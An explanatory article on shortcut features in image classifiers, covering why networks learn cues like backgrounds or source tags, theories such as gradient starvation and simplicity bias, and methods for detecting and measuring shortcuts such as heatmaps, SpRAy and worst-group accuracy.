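# Whether shortcut features can be eliminated from image classifiers

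## What is a shortcut feature in an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "pneumonia". To build one, engineers collect pictures that people have already labelled and run a procedure that adjusts a neural network until its labels mostly match the human ones. These pictures often contain cues that accompany a label but aren't part of what it means, such as the pasture around a cow or a metal token that appears only in one hospital's X-rays. A cue like this is called a shortcut feature when the classifier uses it. A classifier that depends on shortcuts can score well on pictures like those it was trained on and then fail on pictures from elsewhere. Whether shortcuts can be completely removed depends on what "remove" means and what kind of label the classifier is supposed to give.

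### Training and testing

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of each point. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output using adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer receives a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the picture's representation. For each possible label, it multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The network then outputs the label with the highest total.

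Training consists of running labelled pictures through the network, measuring the error, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, many thousands of times. This reduces the average error over the training images, and is called empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary training. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in their survey of the field, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that this average takes no account of incidental attributes such as the background. Training can therefore give weight to any cue that lowers the average error. Many classifiers also start from a pretrained model, a network already trained on a very large general image collection, which engineers then adapt to their own task, usually with far fewer pictures.

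Engineers test whether a network can handle new pictures by holding some back from training. They usually split the collection at random, so the held-out pictures share the regularities of the training pictures, and a network that relies on a shortcut can still pass the test. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a toy task, telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore solve the task using shape, the number of white pixels, or position alone. All three rules give the right answers on held-out pictures from the same source, so testing on those pictures cannot show which rule the network uses. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions,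 their network dropped to random guessing, so it had been using position.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the field's standard example, a thought experiment in which a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cows in the training images stand in green pastures, and most of the camels stand in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because classifying green scenes as cows and beige scenes as camels was enough to reduce its training error.

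Some evidence supports the story. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran photographs of cows through a commercial image-tagging service. It tagged a cow in an alpine pasture as "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another seaside picture the closest tag was "mammal". These three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, and none shows a camel. The paper's main experiment is stronger evidence. It
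used a classifier trained on pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, each fixed in one place. The classifier mislabelled 19.06% of new animal pictures from the camera locations it had trained on and 41.04% of those from other locations. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. Lighting and camera angle also change with location, so these figures measure the combined effect of an unfamiliar place, not the effect of the background alone.

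Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of cows and 1,000 of camels, and 90% of each show the animal on its usual terrain.

| | On grass | On sand |
|---|---|---|
| Cows | 900 | 100 |
| Camels | 100 | 900 |

The link between ground and animal is a spurious correlation: it is present in the data, but the classifier's makers do not want the classifier to use it. (Researchers differ on what makes a correlation spurious.) A shortcut exists only once a model bases its decisions on that correlation. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, makes this distinction part of its formal definition. The cues they do want it to use are called core features. For this task, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) lists the animal's face, shape and body colour.

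Each cell of the table is a group: the images that share both a label and a value of the suspected shortcut. A rule that uses only the background gets 90% of this collection right but fails on every image in the two small groups, so researchers often report accuracy for each group. When animal and background match even more often, overall accuracy no longer shows whether a classifier relies on the shortcut. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021), a set of simulated test problems, includes a version in which they match 99% of the time. On held-out data from that version, a rule that uses only the background scores 99%, the same as a rule that uses only the animal and gets one animal in a hundred wrong.

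An environment is a part of the data gathered under its own conditions, for instance in one country. Arjovsky and colleagues imagined a dataset in which cows stand on pasture in 80% of the pictures from one environment and 90% of those from another. They took this variation as a sign that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. A distribution shift is any difference between the images a classifier is trained on and those it is later used on. If the classifier is used in a region where one animal in ten stands on its usual ground, the accuracy of a rule that identifies animals by the ground alone falls from 90% to 10%.

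Researchers also call reliance on shortcut features "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in its questioner's posture and face. The name now applies to any system that gets right answers from an unintended cue.

### Three meanings of "eliminated"

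Someone who claims to have eliminated the grass shortcut might mean any of three things, and each can be true when the other two are false. The first is that the correlation is gone from the data, so that all four groups are the same size. The second is that the cue can no longer be read from the representation, which is the network's list of numbers for a picture, so nobody could use those numbers to guess better than chance whether the animal stood on grass or sand. The third is that changing the cue no longer changes the decision, so that a cow keeps its label when sand replaces the grass under it.

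A team might adapt a pretrained model on balanced data, with 500 pictures in each of the four groups. If the model's original training data tied cows to grass, its representation may already contain a strong signal for grass, and the adapted classifier may keep using it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) observed this effect in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. They trained a network on pictures in which dogs always appeared with people and cats never did, then adapted it to new pictures of cats and dogs without people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the adapted classifier's predictions, even when the researchers let every layer change. In a simple linear model, they explain, each training step changes the weights only along directions present in the new pictures, so the weight on a cue that appears in none of them stays the same.

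Balancing can still help. Salman and colleagues added an artificial cue, a yellow square, to the original dataset, then spread the same square evenly across the classes of the new one. Retraining all the layers corrected the bias, but retraining only the last layer did not fully correct it. Wang and Russakovsky (2023) are more optimistic. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, they found that relatively minor changes to the new data can correct inherited bias, often with negligible loss of performance.

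A network trained on the same lopsided collection might represent the animal's shape with one number and the ground with another. If the last layer gives the ground a weight of zero, swapping grass for sand never changes the label, even though the correlation is still in the data and the ground can still be read from the second number. Real networks can come fairly close to this. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used Waterbirds, a benchmark of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird against the wrong background. A network trained without even those 240 images got 38.4% right in its worst group, but 94% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. It had learned the birds well but gave the backgrounds too much weight. Retraining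 just the last layer, on a small set in which birds and backgrounds were uncorrelated, made the classifier rely primarily on the bird. However, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that the method can improve accuracy in the worst group and still leave the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

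Researchers test readability by freezing a trained network and fitting a simpler predictor to its representation. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022), for example, fitted a linear predictor of the patient's age to the representation of a frozen network trained to recognise a medical condition. The smaller the predictor's error, the more information about age the representation held. A successful test does not show that the network uses the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work on clinical tasks in which models often encoded age or sex, but this did not always lead to unfair predictions.

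A cue can be readable even from a representation that contains only core features. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) make this point about patients' demographic attributes in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, and it also applies to the cows. If we delete the number for the ground and keep only the animal's shape, an observer who recognises a cow can still guess "grass" and be right nine times in ten. But shape gives no clue to the ground among cows alone, so Parikh and colleagues distinguish readability across all images from readability within a single label.

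Requiring that the ground be unreadable from the representation across all images forces the classifier to make many errors. If the representation carries no information about the ground, the classifier must label the same share *q* of grass pictures and sand pictures "cow". Cows make up 0.9 of the grass pictures and 0.1 of the sand pictures, so the error rate is at least |0.9 − *q*| on grass and at least |*q* − 0.1| on sand. These add up to at least 0.8, so the classifier gets at least 40% of the collection wrong. Some methods still try to remove the unwanted information. Domain adversarial networks, which *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes, add an output that predicts the unwanted attribute and reverse its training signal, which discourages the shared layers from encoding it. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods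 fail to remove the information accurately.

Finally, a cue can control every decision even when it can't be read from the representation. As a contrived example, suppose the representation records only whether the animal stands on its usual ground. In the collection above, 900 of the 1,000 grass pictures match, and so do 900 of the 1,000 sand pictures, so knowing whether a picture matches doesn't help predict the ground. But swapping the ground turns every match into a mismatch, and a classifier that outputs "cow" for a match and "camel" for a mismatch would change its label every time. That classifier would be right only half the time. A useful one must also record the animal, and the animal and the match together determine the ground, although a linear predictor would not fully recover it. The example adapts one from *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023), which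 proves more generally that no set of statistical independences puts any bound on how often a yes-or-no decision survives a change in the cue.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the requirement that a classifier's decisions not depend on the cue. It calls a classifier *f* counterfactually invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for every pair of values *z* and *z*′, where *X*(*z*) is the input as it would have been with the cue set to *z* and all else unchanged. Ordinary datasets do not contain the same cow, in the same pose, on both grass and sand. They can show only a statistical pattern consistent with invariance, such as the classifier recognising cows as often on sand as on grass. The paper states explicitly that such a pattern is necessary for invariance but does not prove it.

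A cue's correlation with the true label also differs from its effect on that label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates this with restaurant reviews. The word "pizza" may be more common in positive reviews, although replacing it with another dish would not change the reviewer's verdict. "Isn't" may be equally common in positive and negative reviews, yet adding it to a sentence reverses the meaning. A balanced dataset therefore doesn't prove that a cue is irrelevant. A shortcut feature is by definition a cue that the classifier uses, so the most direct test of elimination is whether changing the cue changes the classifier's decision. Balancing data and erasing information are better understood as methods for eliminating a shortcut than as tests of whether it has been eliminated.

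### Checkable and contested labels

Nobody seriously disputes which features are core for recognizing cows, but that agreement comes from the people who set the task, not from the pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if the makers of a bird classifier wanted it to sort pictures by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", though they add that people often have clear expectations about it.

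Some image labels can be checked against evidence outside the image. For example, a biopsy, the laboratory examination of a tissue sample, can confirm that a scan shows a tumour. The biopsy does not determine which parts of the scan a classifier may use. But if the classifier depends on a hospital's marker, doctors can find patients whose biopsy results contradict what the marker suggests and count the classifier's mistakes.

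"Beautiful photograph" is a contested label. Suppose a classifier gives high scores to sunsets with saturated colours. One competent judge may call the saturation a superficial cue that happens to accompany popular pictures, while another may say it is a good part of why the picture is beautiful, and no laboratory test can settle the disagreement. Whether shortcuts can be eliminated may therefore depend on the kind of label. The difficulty with the tumour label is to find the cue and stop the classifier from using it, whereas people may not agree on which cues to remove for the photograph label.

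## Why do image classifiers learn shortcuts?

Ordinary training often produces a classifier that relies on the background, even when everyone agrees on the core features, as with cows and camels. The usual explanation is that a network learns simple patterns first, and green and beige are simpler than the outline of an animal in any pose. Once the network has learned the background, it labels most of the training pictures correctly, so little error remains to drive it to learn the animal's shape. It still gets a few pictures wrong because the animal stands on unusual ground, but a large network can memorise those individually.

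### An example with 100 pictures

A classifier might be trained on 100 pictures of cows and camels, 95 of which have a background that matches the animal. The usual measure of error on a picture, cross-entropy loss, is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. Before training, a classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every picture. Once it has learned the background, it might give a probability of 0.98 to the class that matches the background.

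Training updates a classifier using the gradient of the loss, which here measures how quickly the loss would fall if the score for the correct label rose slightly. For cross-entropy, this rate is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so an image it already classifies correctly with high confidence has hardly any influence on the next step.

| | 95 usual pictures | 5 exceptions |
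|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct label | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Loss on each picture | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| Slope on each picture | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Sum of the slopes | 1.9 | 4.9 |

The animal's shape gives the right answer in all 100 pictures, so every picture pushes the network towards using it. At the start, these pushes added up to 50 (100 × 0.5), with 47.5 coming from the 95 usual pictures. Now they add up to 6.8, with only 1.9 coming from the usual pictures, because the loss on those pictures has flattened.

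The five exceptions also push the network away from relying on the background, and at this point their push is stronger than the opposing push from the other pictures, 4.9 to 1.9. If the network could adjust nothing else, its confidence in the background would fall back to 0.95, where the two balance. But it can also lower the loss on the five by learning the shape, or by memorising some detail of each picture, such as an oddly placed rock. Once it has memorised them, their loss is close to zero too, and nothing in the training set pushes it away from the background any more.

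*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named the first half of this process "gradient starvation". *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrated it by training a small network on points in a plane, with two useful cues. When neither cue could separate the classes with a straight line, the network used both. Shifting the points slightly made the horizontal cue sufficient, and the network then ignored the vertical one. Longer training and several standard remedies against overfitting did not change this.

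*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) uses a simple artificial task to show how memorisation lets a model keep relying on a shortcut. A model that cannot memorise starts with the spurious cue, but training examples that contradict the cue eventually force it to switch to the core feature, and it then classifies new exceptions perfectly. If every training example also includes its own identifying numbers, the model uses those numbers for the exceptions and reaches zero training loss without relying on the core feature. It can therefore classify the exceptions in its training set correctly and still fail on new ones. In larger networks, *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes this memorisation to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy on the small groups of exceptions but barely affect it on the large groups.

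### Simplicity bias

So far the example has assumed that the background is easier to learn. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) makes "easier" precise by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from one feature alone. Fewer pieces mean a simpler feature. One piece is enough if one class always has high values and the other low values, but the boundary needs four if the classes alternate in five bands. Other researchers had used simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models, to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues argued that it also makes networks fragile.

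In one experiment, researchers stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four widely used networks learned to tell the two classes apart with 100% accuracy. The researchers then shuffled either the digits or the photographs across the images, so that they no longer matched the labels. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, but shuffling the digits reduced the networks' predictions to chance. The networks had relied on the digits alone, even though one of the four reached 95.4% accuracy when trained only on the photographs.

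Image classifiers can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features are more reliable. Shah and colleagues built a dataset with one simple feature that was right 95% of the time and many complex features that were each always right. Their networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data, although the same networks reached 100% when the researchers removed it. Accuracy on the training data was above 99% in most cases, which suggests that the networks had memorised most of the examples where the simple feature was wrong.

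These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues present the extension to natural images as a conjecture. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that such work relied on partly artificial data because there was no general definition of a "feature". They define the term rigorously and prove the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. The bias can be milder on more natural images. For example, the Waterbirds network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on birds that matched their backgrounds still learned the birds well. A pretrained model may already represent birds before fine-tuning, unlike a network trained from scratch on toy data.

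### When the core feature is easy too

Simplicity can't fully explain why classifiers learn shortcuts. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks where the core feature is simple and always predicts the label correctly, while the spurious feature does so only some of the time. Classifiers still used the spurious feature. The paper traces this to two kinds of imbalance in the data, one statistical and one geometric.

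The statistical cause appears in the first training step. In the collection of 100 pictures, each picture contributes 0.5 to the initial push towards a feature it favours and subtracts 0.5 if it opposes that feature. The push towards the shape is therefore 50, and the push towards the background is 45, because 95 pictures favour it and 5 oppose it. The background gains weight nearly as fast as the shape, even if both are equally easy to learn. Later steps favour the shape, but by then the gradients are small. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's contribution relative to the shape's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. At that rate, what is left after 1,000 steps takes until step 1,000,000 to halve. To test the effect in real networks, they took a balanced set of images and duplicated those where the spurious cue matched the label until they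 outnumbered the others ten to one. The network came to depend more on the cue, although the set contained no new pictures.

The geometric cause arises when a classifier trains for a very long time. A linear classifier then approaches the smallest weights that separate all the training pictures by a fixed margin. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that separating more pictures takes larger weights, and they suspect this is because a bigger collection contains more hard cases. Sorting all 100 pictures by shape therefore takes larger weights than using the background for 95 of them and giving shape just enough weight to get the 5 exceptions right.

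Their theorem bounds the weight *w* that the classifier gives to the background, which is coded as +1 or −1. Let *r* be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the pictures. Then 1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1. If *r* is 0.04, *w* is at least 0.6, so changing the background shifts the score by at least 1.2, enough to reverse the label of any picture that the classifier got right by a margin of 1. If *r* is 1, the upper bound is zero and the classifier ignores the background.

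### A proof for the XOR model

Both theorems apply to linear classifiers, which weigh fixed features and do not learn new ones. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyzes a small nonlinear network through its whole training. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to learn the combination. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

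Early in training, the network's weights on the shortcut and on the core feature, an XOR rule, both grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The shortcut gets a far larger head start because it correlates directly with the label, and it soon determines nearly every prediction. The network then classifies the usual examples by a wide margin *γ*, which multiplies their gradients by about e^(−*γ*) and so slows the growth of the core feature. As the shortcut strengthens, *γ* increases and the core feature grows even more slowly.

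The main theorem covers the case where exceptions are very rare, with λ far below 1/ln *d*. After the network trains on roughly the number of examples that would be enough to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent, its accuracy approaches 100% on the usual examples and 0% on the exceptions as *d* grows. Every training step uses new examples, so memorisation does not cause the failure.

If the share of exceptions stays fixed as *d* grows, the outcome seems better. In simulations with a large enough share, the core feature caught up later in training, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. The shortcut remained in a separate set of neurons, which may be why retraining only the last layer can work. LaBonte and Muthukumar also analysed an idealised single neuron, in which the core feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ) once the shortcut has settled.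 This rate is 0.28 when 5% of the examples are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are, so learning is about three times slower in the second case.

The proof shows that a shortcut can suppress a core feature, but not how strongly this happens in a photo classifier. It covers a two-layer network trained on lists of plus and minus ones, with only one shortcut competing with one core feature. Most image collections contain some exceptions to the shortcut, so they resemble the simulations with encouraging results more than the theorem's setting. But engineers usually train on the same pictures many times, so the network can memorise the exceptions, which it cannot do in the simulations.

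### Architecture and learning rate

A network's design may also affect how readily it learns shortcuts. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture and builds up larger patterns from local ones. A multilayer perceptron connects every pixel to every unit of its first layer. A vision transformer cuts the picture into tiles and combines information from all of them at once. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) compared the three on four standard datasets of small images, two of which show digits. The researchers added a white square of 4 × 4 pixels to each training image, in a position that depended on the image's class, and tested the networks on images with and without the square.

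All three types of classifier were nearly perfect when the images contained the square and much worse when they didn't. The transformers lost the most accuracy and the convolutional networks the least. Suhail, Goel and Sethi added shortcuts based on intensity in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (2026). Transformers without positional encodings (the numbers that mark where each image tile belongs) then made almost no use of the images' real content.

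This ranking may not hold for the large pretrained transformers now common. *Rectify ViT Shortcut Learning by Visual Saliency* (2022) also reports shortcut learning in transformers, but especially in simpler models and on small datasets, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Also, every training image contained a square, so some of the accuracy lost on images without one may reflect their unfamiliarity rather than reliance on the shortcut. Suhail and Sethi leave natural shortcuts and larger models to future work.

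Studies disagree about the effect of the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Suhail and Sethi found that a high rate made all three designs more dependent on the square. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that high rates made networks less dependent on shortcuts across many datasets, including Waterbirds and a version of the stars and moons. They attribute the benefit to the networks' confident mistakes on exceptions to the shortcut.

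The example of the 100 pictures fits their account. As the classifier's confidence in the background rises from 0.80 to 0.98, the five exceptions' share of the total push towards the shape rises from 17% to 72%. Suhail and Sethi's white square matched the class in every training image, so there were no exceptions for their networks to learn from. This difference might reconcile the two findings. If so, a high learning rate would help only when the data contain exceptions.

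### Training or data?

If the animal is clearly visible in every picture, a classifier that used shape alone would make no mistakes on the training set. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) therefore attributes shortcuts to training, since gradient descent on cross-entropy produces models that use the shortcut even though the best predictor for the training data ignores it. In Nagarajan and colleagues' linear tasks, however, the same kind of training produces classifiers that ignore the background when the data contain neither the statistical nor the geometric imbalance. Shortcuts in those tasks therefore depend on both the imbalance in the data and the training procedure.

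Shortcut learning comes more from the data when the core feature is sometimes unclear. If fog hides the animal in some pictures, the ground is evidence of which animal it is, and the most accurate classifier for that collection has to use the ground. Even a flawless training procedure would learn this shortcut, because the goal of ordinary training is only a low average error.

Shortcuts usually come from both the data and the training procedure. The data contain the correlation, and the procedure's bias toward easy cues largely determines how heavily the classifier relies on it. Engineers can change the data or the training procedure, and some replace the usual procedure with generative classifiers, which model the whole picture. Balancing the data removes a particular shortcut's advantage but not the bias toward easy cues. According to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*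 (2022), that bias can do harm even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group's pictures are more complex for the model than another's.

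## How are shortcuts found, and how is their effect measured?

Since a classifier that relies on a shortcut can pass the usual test, researchers examine which parts of a picture, or of the network, drive its decisions. This can reveal cues that nobody had thought of, but it more often suggests a shortcut than proves one. Once researchers suspect a cue, they can measure its effect by adding it to pictures or removing it, or by comparing accuracy on pictures with and without it.

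### Heatmaps and the horse photographs

A heatmap colours each pixel of a picture by how much it contributed to the classifier's decision. One way to compute this is to calculate how much the score for the chosen label would change if the pixel changed slightly. Another, layer-wise relevance propagation, works backwards from the score, dividing it at each layer among the numbers that produced it, until the whole score is distributed among the pixels.

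Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, applied the second method to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. One was a pretrained neural network that they had adapted to the collection, and the other was an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier. Both recognised horses very well. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag. Nobody had noticed that these tags set the horse photographs apart. Removing the tag from these photographs weakened the older classifier's decisions significantly but barely affected the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older classifier's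 prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

Few people will look through thousands of heatmaps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search. Their method, SpRAy (spectral relevance analysis), computes a heatmap for every picture in a class and groups similar heatmaps into clusters, so a person needs to look at only a few from each cluster. The older classifier's heatmaps for horse pictures formed four clusters. One highlighted the horse and its rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding scenery, and the other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures.

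SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so the software padded the others at the edges. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat this as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

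A person still has to work out what each cluster means and whether the cue is legitimate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* points out that SpRAy also provides no statistical test across the whole dataset. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found SpRAy limited as a way to get group labels automatically. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also groups maps of this kind to show recurring patterns, but it starts from attributes that the researchers already know.

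### When nobody suspects the cue

The source tag was visible in the pictures the researchers inspected and easy to recognise. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested harder cases. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) in the training pictures of a single class. To test whether a classifier relied on the cue, they added it to clean pictures that the classifier had put in other classes and counted how many it reassigned to the class with the cue. They judged that the classifier relied on the cue if it reassigned more than 85% of the pictures, and that it did not if it reassigned fewer than 10%.

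They then compared heatmaps from four methods with an ideal map that marks only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the tag on hand X-rays, the heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for classifiers that relied on the tag and between 0.46 and 0.61 for classifiers that ignored it, so they partly highlighted a tag that the second group did not use. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's heatmaps scored higher for the classifier that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71), so anyone who trusted them would have wrongly concluded that the first classifier used the tag.

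The heatmaps did not clearly reveal the shortcut when the inspected pictures lacked the tag or stripes. All four methods also did poorly at detecting the blurred-background shortcut, even on pictures with a blurred background. This may be because a heatmap shows where the evidence is in a picture but not which property of that area matters.

Two other kinds of explanation did little better. One, called TCAV, estimates how strongly the classifier's decision depends on a concept the user supplies. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but had trouble with the blur. The other ranks training pictures by how much they influenced a decision, and helps only if the user already knows which test pictures to try.

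Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a planted cue, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned people about possible cues, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with the other two.

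Some later results are more favourable. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure of how well explanations reveal unknown cues, and suggests in its subtitle that some explanations "may be effective". In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), the researchers planted a patch in some of the training pictures, and their maps concentrated more on it as the share of patched pictures grew. But they knew about the patch and tested pictures that contained it.

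*Hide and Seek* (2026) comes closer to the case of an unknown cue. It trained classifiers with a shortcut planted at eleven rates, from 0% to 100%, and measured how much importance its method gave to real concepts. This importance fell as the classifiers came to depend on the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. Such a fall could warn engineers that something else is driving the decisions, but it would not identify the cause. To notice the fall, they would also need a comparable clean classifier, and the evidence comes from the method's developers.

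### Inspecting single features

Researchers can also examine what each number in a network's representation responds to. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, did this for 232 of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a network trained to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors, because the numbers in such a network's representation often match things people can recognise. For each class, they took the five numbers that contributed most to the label. For each number, crowd workers saw the five pictures in which it was highest, with heatmaps, and judged whether it responded to the object itself, a separate object or the background.

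The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. Singla and Feizi then used heatmaps to find the core and spurious regions in many more pictures, and added noise to one or the other. The accuracy of four standard networks fell by similar amounts whichever region was noisy, although noise in the core regions should do far more damage. For the class "drake", noise in a spurious region lowered one network's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for noise in a core region.

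A shortcut can also be spread over several numbers, or share a number with an unrelated feature. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for the combinations of numbers that varied most among pictures of the same class. One researcher spent about 13 hours inspecting ten combinations for each of the 1,000 classes, and a second checked the findings. They agreed on 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

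One of these was a bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the training pictures of hummingbirds and partly visible in another 15%. Inspecting single numbers had missed it. Neuhaus and colleagues found photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four networks labelled them "hummingbird", sometimes even when bees were on the feeder and "bee" was an available label.

They then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features, so that others could test any ImageNet classifier. The test score is the probability that a classifier rates a real picture of the class higher for that label than a picture showing only the shortcut. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that can't tell the two kinds of picture apart scores 0.5. The network used for the search averaged 0.63, and the best network in the main comparison, trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, reached 0.943. These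 figures probably exaggerate how often shortcuts mislead networks in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only pictures that had fooled at least two of four networks.

Both searches require a person to recognise a feature from a handful of pictures. Singla and Feizi warn that their search may miss cues that have no specific location in the picture, such as a person's gender or race. Each search also examined only five or ten features per class, so a class missing from both lists may still have shortcuts.

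### Changing only the cue

Pasting a tag onto the Ferrari changed nothing else in the picture. A test like this requires someone to already suspect the cue and be able to edit it without altering the rest of the image. That is easy with a tag but much harder with the subtle differences between images from two X-ray machines.

The edit can also introduce a new cue. If researchers cover an object with a grey rectangle, the classifier may react to the rectangle instead of the missing object, an error known as missingness bias. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2026) avoids this error by removing tiles instead of covering them, since a vision transformer can process an incomplete set. The method leaves out each of a picture's 196 tiles in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. It then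 divides the average fall for tiles outside a box around the object by the average fall for tiles inside the box. A ratio above 1 suggests that the surroundings matter more than the object.

This test can be run without a suspected cue, but it requires a box around the object. It counts everything inside the box as core, including any grass between a cow's legs. It may also underestimate the effect of a cue that covers many tiles, because leaving out one tile of sand leaves plenty of sand in the picture.

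Classifiers also rely on shortcuts to varying degrees. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) used test pictures in which the object and the shortcut were controlled separately. The classifier mostly followed the object when the training data linked the label only weakly to the background or colour, but mostly followed the shortcut when the link was strong. Counting changed labels can miss partial reliance. If replacing grass with sand lowers the probability of "cow" from 0.95 to 0.60, the background clearly matters, but the label stays the same.

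### Accuracy by group

Without edited pictures, researchers can compare accuracy across groups. A collection of cows and camels might have the following shares, and a classifier that uses only the ground would get these results:

| Group | Share of pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 49% | 100% |
| Cows on sand | 1% | 0% |
| Camels on grass | 1% | 0% |
| Camels on sand | 49% | 100% |

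Average accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier gets right, here 98%. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies, each counting equally, which is 50%. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, 0%. A classifier that used only the animal and got 90% right in every group would score 90% on all three measures, so anyone who compared the two classifiers only on average accuracy would choose the one that uses the shortcut.

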